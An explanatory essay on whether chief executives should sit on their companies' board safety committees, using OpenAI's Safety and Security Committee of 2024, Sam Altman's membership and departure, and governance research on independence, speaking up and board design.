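# Chief executives on their own companies' safety oversight committees

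## What is a board safety committee, and when is it independent?

A board safety committee is a group of directors assigned by a company's full board to oversee safety. Its members read reports on the hazards of the company's products and question the people who manage those hazards. At some companies, they can also hold back a product. Some companies let the chief executive sit on this committee, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did from May to September 2024. Since the committee exists partly to check the chief executive's decisions, this looks like a clear conflict of interest. How much difference it makes depends on what else the chief executive controls.

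### What a board does

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors who form the board. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs the many American companies that incorporate in Delaware, a corporation's business is to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language account of its company law, describes the directors' duty as managing the corporation or overseeing its management. In a large company, the board mostly oversees, and executives run the business from day to day. The board sets major policies, weighs the largest risks and, according to a handbook for public companies by the law firm Perkins Coie, approves the hiring, firing and pay of the executives. The chief executive therefore formally works for the board.

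The board and management overlap because the chief executive usually has a seat on the board. An inside director is a board member who also works for the company. An independent director has no job at the company and no tie likely to bias their decisions. Some directors are neither, such as a founder who left the payroll last year or a partner in a firm that sells the company most of its computing power.

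Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees. In Delaware, a committee consists of one or more directors and can use nearly all of the board's powers over the business, but only as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws provide. So one safety committee may have the power to stop a launch, while another may only read reports and offer advice. The Financial Reporting Council, the British regulator, recommends in its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) that companies publish each committee's terms of reference, which set out its duties and authority. The full board stays responsible for the important decisions, whatever it has delegated.

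### Three layers of safety review

Directors usually see a safety problem only after a management safety group has looked at it. This group is made up of employees who review safety and report to the company's executives. Its members know the most because they run the tests, see the raw results and hear about trouble before anyone writes it down. But they can stop only what the executives allow them to stop, and a chief executive who has given the group a veto can generally take it back.

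The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, offers a partial remedy by separating the executives responsible for managing a risk, such as a head of research or a head of product, from an executive who monitors it, such as a chief risk officer. The monitoring executive must not also be responsible for the activities that produce the risk. This rule bars self-review, in which people judge decisions they made or are answerable for.

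A board safety committee knows less than the company's employees but may be able to stop more. Its members mostly have other jobs and depend on what the company sends them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faon reports from the company's officers and employees. The committee's authority comes from the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. The European Commission assigns risk oversight to a committee of the board in its "supervisory function", meaning its role in overseeing executive decisions. A chief executive on that committee would both own the risk and oversee it. The chapter containing this rule does not expressly ban that, although its glossary suggests that different people, or distinct parts of the board, would do the two jobs.

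OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines the work of outside assessors as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, a developer's claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. The company decides what these assessors can see. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Testing then is too late for dangers that arise while the company is training the model or using it internally.

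Outside evaluators gained wider access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, including Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the reporter Huo Jingnan found the pilot much more restrictive than that in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

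Assessors also cannot always publish what they see. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers who cannot check the reasoning at least know that part of it is missing.

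An outside assessor holds no office in the company, so it cannot stop a release unless a contract or law gives it that power. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions. Someone with authority has to act on those findings. The European Commission would have both internal and external assurance about risk management go to the board's supervisory side or another suitable independent body. The membership of the board's committee therefore matters to the other two layers as well.

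### Four ways a chief executive can be present

The most conspicuous way for a chief executive to shape a safety committee is to chair the board or the committee itself. Researchers use the term "CEO duality" when one person is both chief executive and board chair. The UK Corporate Governance Code, reproduced in White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024), advises against this, though a listed company may depart from the advice if it explains why. A board chair sets the agenda and is responsible for the quality of the information directors receive. The FRC also expects the chair to ensure that committees have proper terms of reference and that their membership changes from time to time. A chief executive who chairs the board can therefore shape a safety committee without belonging to it. A chief executive might also chair the committee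 and decide what it discusses and for how long.

A chief executive may chair the board, sit on a committee, do both or do neither. Findings about CEO duality, where the chief executive also chairs the board, concern the leadership of the whole board across all its business. A committee seat carries one vote on one subject, and someone else often chairs the committee. Findings about duality are therefore only indirect evidence about committee seats, and they could mislead in either direction. The seat carries less power than the board chair, but the committee is smaller and its subject is closer to the chief executive's own decisions.

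The influence of a chief executive's vote depends partly on how many committee members attend and what happens in a tie. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of a committee's members makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. If all four members of a committee attend, a motion needs three votes, so the chief executive and one ally can block any motion but can't pass one on their own. A two-two split therefore stops a product launch that needs the committee's approval, but allows one that goes ahead unless the committee objects. If one of the other members is absent, the remaining three still make a quorum, and the chief executive and the ally can pass motions by two votes to one.

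A chief executive can also attend regularly without a vote. The FRC advises that only a committee's chair and members are entitled to be present, and that anyone else comes by invitation. A committee has good reasons to invite the person who knows the business best, but directors and staff may hold back in front of the boss. Boards deal with this through executive sessions, which are meetings with few or no managers in the room. NACD's *Executive Sessions* (2024), a briefing from an American association of company directors, gives the minimum as one a year for companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and two for those on Nasdaq. Those minimums apply to full boards, so a safety committee that always met with the chief executive present would break neither.

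Lastly, a chief executive can be absent from the room and still control what the committee is told. The FRC makes the chief executive responsible for ensuring that management gives directors accurate, timely and clear information, and for explaining in a balanced way where senior managers disagree. A chief executive who wants a particular answer can leave out the disagreement, and the directors may have no way of noticing. It therefore matters whether the reporting line, the route by which information reaches a committee, runs through the chief executive or around them.

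### Formal independence and independence in practice

Formal independence concerns who may sit on a committee. The UK Corporate Governance Code lists circumstances that are likely to impair a director's independence, or could appear to. They include employment at the company within the last five years, a material business relationship with it within the last three, close family ties to its senior employees, and more than nine years on the board. Other rulebooks differ in the details. The New York Stock Exchange lets the board decide whether a director is independent, subject to fixed exclusions. The UK Code sets membership requirements for the audit, pay and nomination committees. For any other committee, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) tells companies to check whether another regulation applies. If none does, the board decides how independent its safety committee is.

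A committee can pass every formal test of independence and still be unable to oppose the chief executive, so it also matters who chose the members. At the investment bank Moelis & Company, an agreement gave the chief executive, Ken Moelis, the right to select a majority of the board and determine the composition of any board committee. A pension fund that held the company's stock challenged the agreement in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, which Justia summarises. Directors he selected could each have met an independence test and still have owed their seats to him. Few chief executives have such a contract, but many have worked with their boards long enough to have had a say in most of the appointments.

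A committee's independence also depends on who staffs it. In British companies, the company secretary's office drafts the agenda, gathers the papers and writes the minutes. The FRC wants the secretary to report to the board's chair on governance and a board committee to set the secretary's pay, but accepts that the secretary may answer to the chief executive for other duties. A committee that can hire its own experts at the company's expense depends less on any of these people.

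A committee's independence also depends on whether its terms of reference give members the power to say no, and on what happens if the full board overrules them. The FRC proposes that a committee that cannot resolve a disagreement with the board should have the right to report it to shareholders in the annual report. The threat of such a report is real in a listed company but much weaker in a private company with a handful of investors.

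### An invented launch

Suppose an AI company called Tern plans to release a model on 1 June, a date its chief executive has promised investors. In May, the management safety group finds that the model gives usable help with breaking into computer networks in 4 of 50 attempts, and asks for six weeks to fix this. The chief executive decides to add a filter and launch on time. An outside assessor who has had ten days with the finished model finds the same weakness, but Tern's lawyers must approve anything the assessor publishes. The question of whether to delay the release goes to the board safety committee, which consists of three independent directors and the chief executive.

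When the committee votes, Tern's chief executive is reviewing her own decision. The committee can only object to launches, so a tied vote lets the launch go ahead on 1 June, and she needs one ally to get a tie. If the board takes her off the committee but she keeps attending, the directors have to ask the head of the safety group about the six weeks while she, his boss, listens. If they stop inviting her, her office still edits the paper they receive and replaces the 4 in 50 figure with "residual risk, mitigated". If she also chairs the board, she decides how long the committee gets to present its doubts to the other directors.

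By now every member of the committee is formally independent. But she proposed two of the three, and her staff write the minutes.

Tern could instead put its chief executive back on the committee with a vote and change the other arrangements. The safety group would send its full results straight to the committee's chair. The independent directors would question the group's head privately before the chief executive joined the meeting, and they would have money to hire their own tester. Releasing a model would require three of the four votes. The membership list would look worse than before, but the directors would hear about the 4 in 50, and any two of them could hold the launch.

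## How did OpenAI's chief executive join its safety committee, and why did he leave?

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 and made Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, a member. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a new line-up without him and gave no reason for his departure. The committee also got a new chair and new powers that day, so it is hard to tell what difference his departure made.

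### The months before the committee

The board had fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors revolted, TIME recounts, and he soon returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had voted him out, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

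In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned from OpenAI. The team worked on keeping AI systems under human control even if they became more intelligent than people. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities. OpenAI then dissolved the team. That month, critics also attacked the company for asking departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised it. OpenAI said it had not enforced these terms and would remove them.

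*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that the new committee came less than ten days after the Superalignment team ended. Many people were already asking whether OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously, so they paid attention to who was on the committee.

### Six of the nine members worked for OpenAI

In the post announcing the committee, OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it. Bret Taylor, who chaired the full board, would also chair the committee. The others were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Altman.

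Five senior employees joined them:

- Aleksander Madry, head of Preparedness, the team that tracks catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models
- Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems
- John Schulman, who led research on alignment
- Matt Knight, who was in charge of security
- Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist

Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, and Altman was the boss of the other five. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June when he became a director, after which six of the ten members worked for OpenAI.

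OpenAI's committee was part board safety committee and part management safety group. The founding post did not specify whether the employees on it could vote. If they could, people who worked for OpenAI had a majority. If only directors could, Altman had one vote in four, and one in five after Nakasone joined. Under ordinary majority voting, he would then have needed the votes of two other directors to pass anything.

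The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so committee votes mattered less. But Altman also sat on the board and could argue against a recommendation in both places. If the board adopted it anyway, he would be responsible, as chief executive, for carrying it out.

The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing OpenAI's "processes and safeguards". Altman was responsible for all of these as chief executive, and each of the five employees on the committee ran some of them, so they were reviewing their own work. OpenAI promised to consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, but they would not be members of the committee.

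### How people reacted to Altman's seat

On the day of the announcement, Morris wrote in Fortune that Altman's oversight of the committee "could be scrutinized". The article described him as leading the new group, which slightly overstated his role, since Taylor was the chair. Business Insider's *Sam Altman is leaving a key OpenAI board* (2024) reported in September that unnamed critics had doubted whether the committee could be a watchdog with the chief executive on it.

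Toner and McCauley made a broader objection in an essay for The Economist that May. They argued that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable without outside oversight, even if everyone involved meant well. If they are right, removing Altman from the committee would not solve the main problem, because even a committee made up entirely of independent directors is part of the company it oversees.

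The reports in Fortune, TIME and Business Insider quote no one defending Altman's seat. The membership would make some sense for a working group that had three months to rewrite the company's procedures, since its members would also have to put them into practice. OpenAI did not give this or any other reason for including him in the post announcing the committee.

### What former directors said about Altman

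Altman's seat was especially sensitive because former directors had accused him of misleading the board. On the day OpenAI announced the committee, Toner shared a podcast interview about his firing. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, according to Fortune (2024). She added that Altman could always find an innocent-sounding explanation when they raised concerns.

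One of the accusations was about a safety review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's newest model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

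If this account is right, the joint committee had done its work, and the harm came from the directors hearing about the result from the chief executive, whom they at first had no reason to doubt. Removing him from a safety committee would not prevent this if its members still relied on him to tell them what the company's experts had found.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A better-known accusation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body separate from the board of directors, reviewed new models before release. Altman's accusers say he falsely claimed the model did not need this review.

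Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave the fullest sworn account. The court played a video of her testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against Altman and the company. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model could skip the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

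Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that he and Altman had told her different things. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. Neither Peters nor Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, names the model, but the details match the accusation about GPT-4 Turbo.

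Other accounts differ on whom Altman misled. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, states that Altman gave the board incorrect information during the launch. McCauley also testified that he had been dishonest about it. Murati said he made the false statement to her.

Whether Altman misled only Murati or also the directors matters for the question of committee seats. Murati was a senior executive who could check with the legal department, which a part-time director would have found much harder. If he also misled the directors, the people responsible for supervising him had false information about whether a safety check was necessary. Murati's testimony is good evidence that he misled her, but weak evidence on whether he misled the directors.

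The accusation also appeared in a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever sent to the independent directors in 2023. But Sutskever testified that he got the story secondhand from Murati, did not check it with Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

Murati now runs a competing AI company, which may make readers cautious about her account. But she did not simply side with the directors. She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and testified that the decision to fire him had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

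Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

The first half of that assumption conflicts with Murati's testimony that the model did go through the review. The second half is consistent with her testimony. Schizer separately called it unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give the board complete and reliable information. He was a paid witness who estimated his fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000. He gave his opinion on facts supplied to him and had no evidence of his own about what Altman said.

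### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026 and rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither report includes a specific answer from him about GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI argued more broadly that Musk had sued mainly to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

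Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its founding commitment to remain a nonprofit and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves, so the case was never going to settle what happened with the review. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The court heard the evidence about GPT-4 Turbo because it was relevant to Altman's honesty and to how well the board had supervised him.

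On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Musk's complaints were justified, so Murati's account remains sworn testimony that no court has accepted or rejected.

Most of this detail became public only after Altman left the SSC. In May 2024, outsiders had Toner's interview and the old board's brief statement about his lack of candour, which were enough to make his seat controversial.

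### The committee without Altman

By September, two of the five employees on the original committee no longer held the jobs they had when they joined it. In July, OpenAI took Madry off the Preparedness team without announcing it, and he moved to research on AI reasoning, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A former senior employee told its author that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Schulman left for Anthropic in August. The same month, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board.

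OpenAI published the results of the 90-day review in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) on 16 September, 111 days after it announced the committee. The first recommendation was to establish "independent governance" for safety and security. The SSC would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the company's employees all left the committee.

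The other four recommendations were to strengthen security, publish more about OpenAI's safety work, cooperate more with outside organisations, and combine the company's safety rules for developing and releasing models into a single framework. The SSC would approve that framework. It would also receive regular reports on technical tests of current and future models, and on the monitoring of models after release.

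The largest change was that the committee, together with the full board, would now oversee launches and have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether the committee could order a delay if the rest of the board disagreed, and Altman still sat on the full board. In 2025, OpenAI made agreements with two state attorneys general that bear on the committee's powers, and Kolter has since testified about delayed releases.

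Altman also kept some influence over what the committee heard. OpenAI said that "company leadership", which he headed, would brief the SSC on safety evaluations before major releases. It also promised regular contact between the committee and representatives of the safety and security teams. This could let members get information independently of Altman, but only if employees felt free to contradict the official briefing. OpenAI did not say whether those employees would meet the committee without managers present.

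The SSC reviewed the criteria that OpenAI used to judge whether o1, its new series of reasoning models, was fit for release, along with the results of the safety tests. OpenAI had already released o1 models when it announced the committee's new membership, so the old committee carried out any review before that release. OpenAI did not disclose whether Altman took part or whether anyone on the committee had wanted to wait.

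### Why did Altman leave?

OpenAI did not mention Altman's departure in its September post, which listed the committee's four members without him. When Obsolete asked about his departure in April 2025, a company spokesperson declined to comment.

The usual explanation for Altman's departure is inferred from the post. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly" removed him to address concerns about conflicts of interest. TIME also attributed his exit to the recommendation for independent governance. This is probably right, because a chief executive cannot be an independent director and OpenAI had just promised an independent committee. It also explains why the five employees had to leave.

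It does not explain why Taylor left, because he chaired the board but was not an employee. OpenAI gave no reason for his exit either. The directors may have wanted a chair with technical knowledge, or thought that the board's chair should not also run a committee that reports to the board. They may also have wanted a clean break with the old group.

Altman belonged to the committee that recommended independent governance and to the board that adopted it. OpenAI has not published the votes, so he may have supported the change or argued against it and lost. The recommendation shows that a committee could propose continuing without the chief executive while he was still a member, though by then OpenAI had faced months of public criticism over safety.

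### Several changes on one day

| | From 28 May 2024 | From 16 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor, also chair of the full board | Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning |
| Other directors | Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman; Paul Nakasone from June | Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman |
| Other employees | Five senior technical and security staff | None |
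| Members who worked for OpenAI | 6 of 9, then 6 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Power over a release | Could make recommendations to the full board | Could, along with the full board, delay a release |
| Role in safety rules | Reviewed them and proposed changes | Approves the company's safety framework |

Altman's departure was one of several changes that could affect how the committee behaves. If the new SSC delays a model, the obvious explanation is that it now has the authority to do so, whereas the old committee could only have recommended a delay, whoever its members were. If the new committee asks harder technical questions, the reason may be Kolter's expertise.

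Losing the five employees could have weakened the committee's oversight in one respect. The heads of safety and security had been full members and could speak up whenever a director misunderstood a test result. After September, the directors depended on briefings and reports. They may have been freer to disagree with management, but they may also have known less about what was happening inside the company.

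There is also very little to compare the new committee with. The old one lasted less than four months and spent most of that time reviewing procedures, and OpenAI mentioned only one launch, o1, in its account of the committee's work. To learn what effect Altman's membership had, OpenAI would have had to remove only him for a while, keeping Taylor as chair, the five employees as members and the committee's role advisory.

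## What are the arguments for and against giving the chief executive a seat?

OpenAI's history can't settle this question. The main arguments come from economists and management scholars, who were mostly concerned with shareholders' money. Some of their reasoning applies to safety review with little change, but some depends on conditions that a safety committee doesn't meet.

### Separating proposals from approval

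In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result and rewarding or penalising the people responsible. They argue that managers who don't bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions may serve themselves at the owners' expense, and that organisations with such managers tend to survive by having some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and check them.

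This idea is central to agency theory, the study of what goes wrong when one person acts on behalf of another. Accountants apply it when they recommend that an employee who bills customers should not also record their payments. A shopkeeper who owns the whole business can do both jobs, because any money that goes missing is the shopkeeper's own.

A chief executive usually proposes the launch of an AI model and then carries it out. On a safety committee with power over launches, they would also help approve the launch and check how it went. Combining these roles is less of a problem for a shopkeeper who owns the shop, because the shopkeeper bears most of the losses from a bad decision. A chief executive who owned an entire AI company would bear its financial losses, but not the harm to a hospital if someone used the model to break into its network. Independent directors don't bear that harm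 either, but they usually have less to gain or lose from the launch date.

Still, Fama and Jensen don't rule out a seat. They consider management and control separate as long as no individual has "exclusive" rights to both over the same decision, and a chief executive with one vote in four doesn't have exclusive control. They even expect the board of a large company to include several top managers, who know the business and can tell the directors about each other's performance. They want outside directors to handle the tasks where managers' interests conflict most with the owners', such as setting executives' pay. Approving a launch that the chief executive has promised to investors looks more like one of these tasks than like ordinary business.

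Fama and Jensen are stricter about nonprofits. A hostile bidder can buy a badly run listed company and replace its managers, but a nonprofit can't be bought this way. Nonprofit boards therefore generally have few or no employees as voting members. This is an argument against giving OpenAI's chief executive a vote, because a nonprofit controls OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because Fama and Jensen were writing about charities and universities partly funded by donations, and OpenAI also has investors.

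Self-review can distort a decision even when everyone is honest. At Tern, the invented AI company, the chief executive has already made plans that depend on her filter by the time the committee asks whether it is good enough. She may therefore sincerely find the evidence for the filter more convincing than a newcomer would.

### What people will say in front of the boss

Another objection is that employees and directors speak less freely when the chief executive is in the room. The best evidence on this comes from factories and hospitals, so it applies to boardrooms only by analogy.

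*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The researchers asked 2,245 workers by phone whether their direct supervisor had threatened or harassed them, according to VoxDev. They asked some workers directly. For others, chosen at random, the survey system recorded some answers as complaints regardless of what the worker had said. A supervisor who learned of a complaint therefore couldn't be sure the worker had made it, but the researchers could subtract the expected number of false complaints from the total.

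Under direct questioning, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the added protection raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%, to about 6%, 7% and 14%. Removing information about workers' teams from their answers did not, on its own, significantly increase reporting. The experiment shows that fear of exposure can hide most of a problem from a company's leaders. But supervisors did not hear the answers in either group, and a worker reporting harassment takes a different risk from an engineer reporting a bad test result.

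The evidence from hospitals is closer to safety review, though less clear. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, doctors and nurses in cancer care read descriptions of errors and rated how likely they were to speak up. Between 45% and 96% said they would, depending on the case. Lower-ranking staff found the decision harder and more uncomfortable. The potential harm to the patient strongly affected people's willingness to speak up, but only slightly more than their discomfort did. Staff were predicting their own behaviour, and they may speak up less often in practice.

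*Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, a survey of 81 trainees, found that rank made less difference. About 57% said they were likely to point out a breach of sterile technique to a senior radiologist, compared with 56% for a fellow resident and 67% for a nurse. *Facing hierarchy* cites a simulation in which trainee anaesthetists struggled to challenge a supervisor's mistake whether the hierarchy was steep or flat. A friendly, informal chief executive may therefore still hear few objections.

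Interviews with surgical teams in *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery* suggest two reasons for this silence. Junior surgeons often assumed the senior surgeon knew better, while other operating-room staff mainly feared a bad reaction. Having the chief executive leave the room would help an AI researcher who fears her reaction, but it would do less for one who assumes she has seen reassuring evidence from another team.

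Directors hold back too. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, reported in *Unpacking board culture*, 43% of directors on boards chaired by an executive said it was hard to voice dissent, compared with 35% on boards with an independent or non-executive chair. A committee seat alone may have a smaller effect than this gap of eight percentage points.

### What the chief executive brings

The chief executive usually knows more than anyone else about how the parts of the company fit together. The head of the safety group may understand a test result better, but the chief executive knows what the company has promised customers and which engineers could work on a fix. Directors who meet a few times a year would struggle to get all this from a written report.

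A biased insider can inform the other directors even by staying silent. *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2014) presents a mathematical model of directors who each have private information, when sharing it takes effort. In one example, a company receives a takeover bid that an inside director wants to defeat. The other directors expect him to produce any evidence that the bid is too low. If he says nothing, they infer that he has none and become more likely to accept the bid. This gives him a strong reason to make the effort to speak.

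Similarly, if a chief executive who wants to launch a model offers no evidence that the filter works, the directors can infer that she probably has none. But they have to know enough to ask about the filter, and this inference gives her no reason to volunteer evidence of danger.

Experiments give some support to mixed boards. In *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior*, Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003) had people play informed insiders and uninformed but trustworthy "watchdogs". Boards with a majority of watchdogs could get the policies best for the institution, even though the insiders knew more. Gillette, Noe and Rebello later compared several designs in *Board structures around the world*. Single boards controlled by outsiders did well whether they had one insider or several. Two-tier boards adopted the best policies for the institution more often than insider-controlled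 boards did, but they also rejected many good projects.

These results suggest that one executive among several independent directors will not necessarily take over a committee. But the players had no long history together and did not owe their seats to the insider. The experimenters also counted excessive caution as a loss of value, and excessive caution is less of a concern if a wrong approval could injure people and a wrong refusal causes a six-week delay.

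A chief executive can also commit money and staff during the meeting. If Tern's directors want more testing, Tern's chief executive can assign ten engineers to it that afternoon, whereas a committee without her has to send a request and wait. She also becomes answerable for the outcome. If she votes for a delay, she can't easily tell employees that outsiders forced it on the company.

Both benefits are real but modest. The chief executive can promise to provide engineers without having a vote, and the board can already hold her responsible for safety because it can dismiss her. Her vote may even make it less clear who is responsible. If a launch goes wrong, she can point out that the committee approved it, and the directors can reply that she was on the committee.

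### Stewards as well as agents

Much of the case against the seat assumes that executives will put their own interests first if they can. Donaldson and Davis (1991) challenge that assumption in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory*. Stewardship theory holds that managers want to do their jobs well and see the organisation succeed, and that they need clear authority more than policing. On that basis, Donaldson and Davis argue that shareholders do better when the chief executive also chairs the board.

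The theory implies that a good chief executive would bring safety problems to the directors herself. Excluding her from the committee would signal the directors' distrust and remove someone who wants to fix the problems and has the power to do so. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because many people who run AI companies have spent years warning about the dangers of AI.

But being loyal to a company is different from protecting the public. A devoted steward could honestly decide that her company must launch now because a less careful competitor is about to. She could also be wrong about a test result.

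Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson later tried to reconcile the two views of managers in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997). If some executives are stewards and others are not, a board has to design its committee without being sure which kind it has hired. Failing to check an untrustworthy executive could do far more harm, when the product is dangerous, than the time and goodwill lost by checking a trustworthy one. The board therefore has good reason to choose rules that work for both.

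### Why a stricter board may learn less

Another argument for weaker oversight applies even if the chief executive is selfish. *A theory of friendly boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) considers a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive, who has information the directors lack and decides whether to share it. Sharing it leads to better advice, but it also helps the directors see when they should overrule the chief executive, who wants to stay in control. Sharing is riskier with independent directors because they are tougher monitors.

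As an invented example, suppose Tern's chief executive gains 10 points from good advice and loses 40 if the board overrules her. With a lenient board, sharing what she knows makes her 15 percentage points more likely to be overruled. Her expected loss is 0.15 × 40 = 6 points, which is less than 10, so she shares it. With a strict board, sharing makes her 50 percentage points more likely to be overruled. Her expected loss is then 20 points, so she keeps quiet, and the strict directors never get information they would have used well.

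A less independent board does better when the directors badly need the chief executive's information, can't get it elsewhere, and would lose it by being strict. If the chief executive would share it anyway, or the directors can learn it from someone else, leniency only weakens oversight.

In *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, Adams (2009) looked for signs of this among directors and chief executives of listed Swedish companies. She surveyed all 1,796 who lived in Sweden, and 628 responded. Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt that they were better informed and took more part in board discussions than directors who mainly monitored management. This fits the theory, but chief executives may ask for advice from directors who already know a lot. Adams also cautions that surveys measure what people believe, which may differ from what they do.

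The basic conflict in the theory carries over to safety review, since an executive who reports a dangerous test result gives the committee a reason to delay the launch. Other assumptions fit less well:

- **The chief executive wants the board's advice.** A safety committee mostly gives or refuses permission, so she gains less by talking to it, however friendly it is. A member with rare technical knowledge might change that.
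- **The directors depend on the chief executive for information.** At an AI company, the safety group runs the tests and could send its results straight to the committee.
- **Shareholders bear the costs of weak monitoring.** They also get the benefits of better advice, so they can weigh one against the other. When a dangerous model harms the public, many of the losers had no share in the gains.

The theory also concerns how strict the directors are, which is only loosely related to whether the chief executive has a seat. She could sit on a committee with three tough critics, and a committee without her could consist of three old friends. Ferreira and Adams therefore give a better reason to worry about what an independent committee will be told than to put the chief executive on it.

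### Hearing about a problem and acting on it

A committee can stop a dangerous launch only if it hears about the problem and then acts on it. The chance of both is the chance that it hears multiplied by the chance that it acts once it has heard. The figures in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of hearing | Chance of acting, having heard | Chance of stopping the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
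| Chief executive is a member | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Chief executive is not a member | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Chief executive is not a member, and a reporting line runs around them | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

Removing the chief executive makes the committee much more willing to act but less well informed. Out of 100 dangerous launches, it would stop 48 instead of 45. But if its chance of hearing about a danger were slightly lower, at 0.55 instead of 0.6, it would stop only 44, and the company would be safer keeping the chief executive on the committee.

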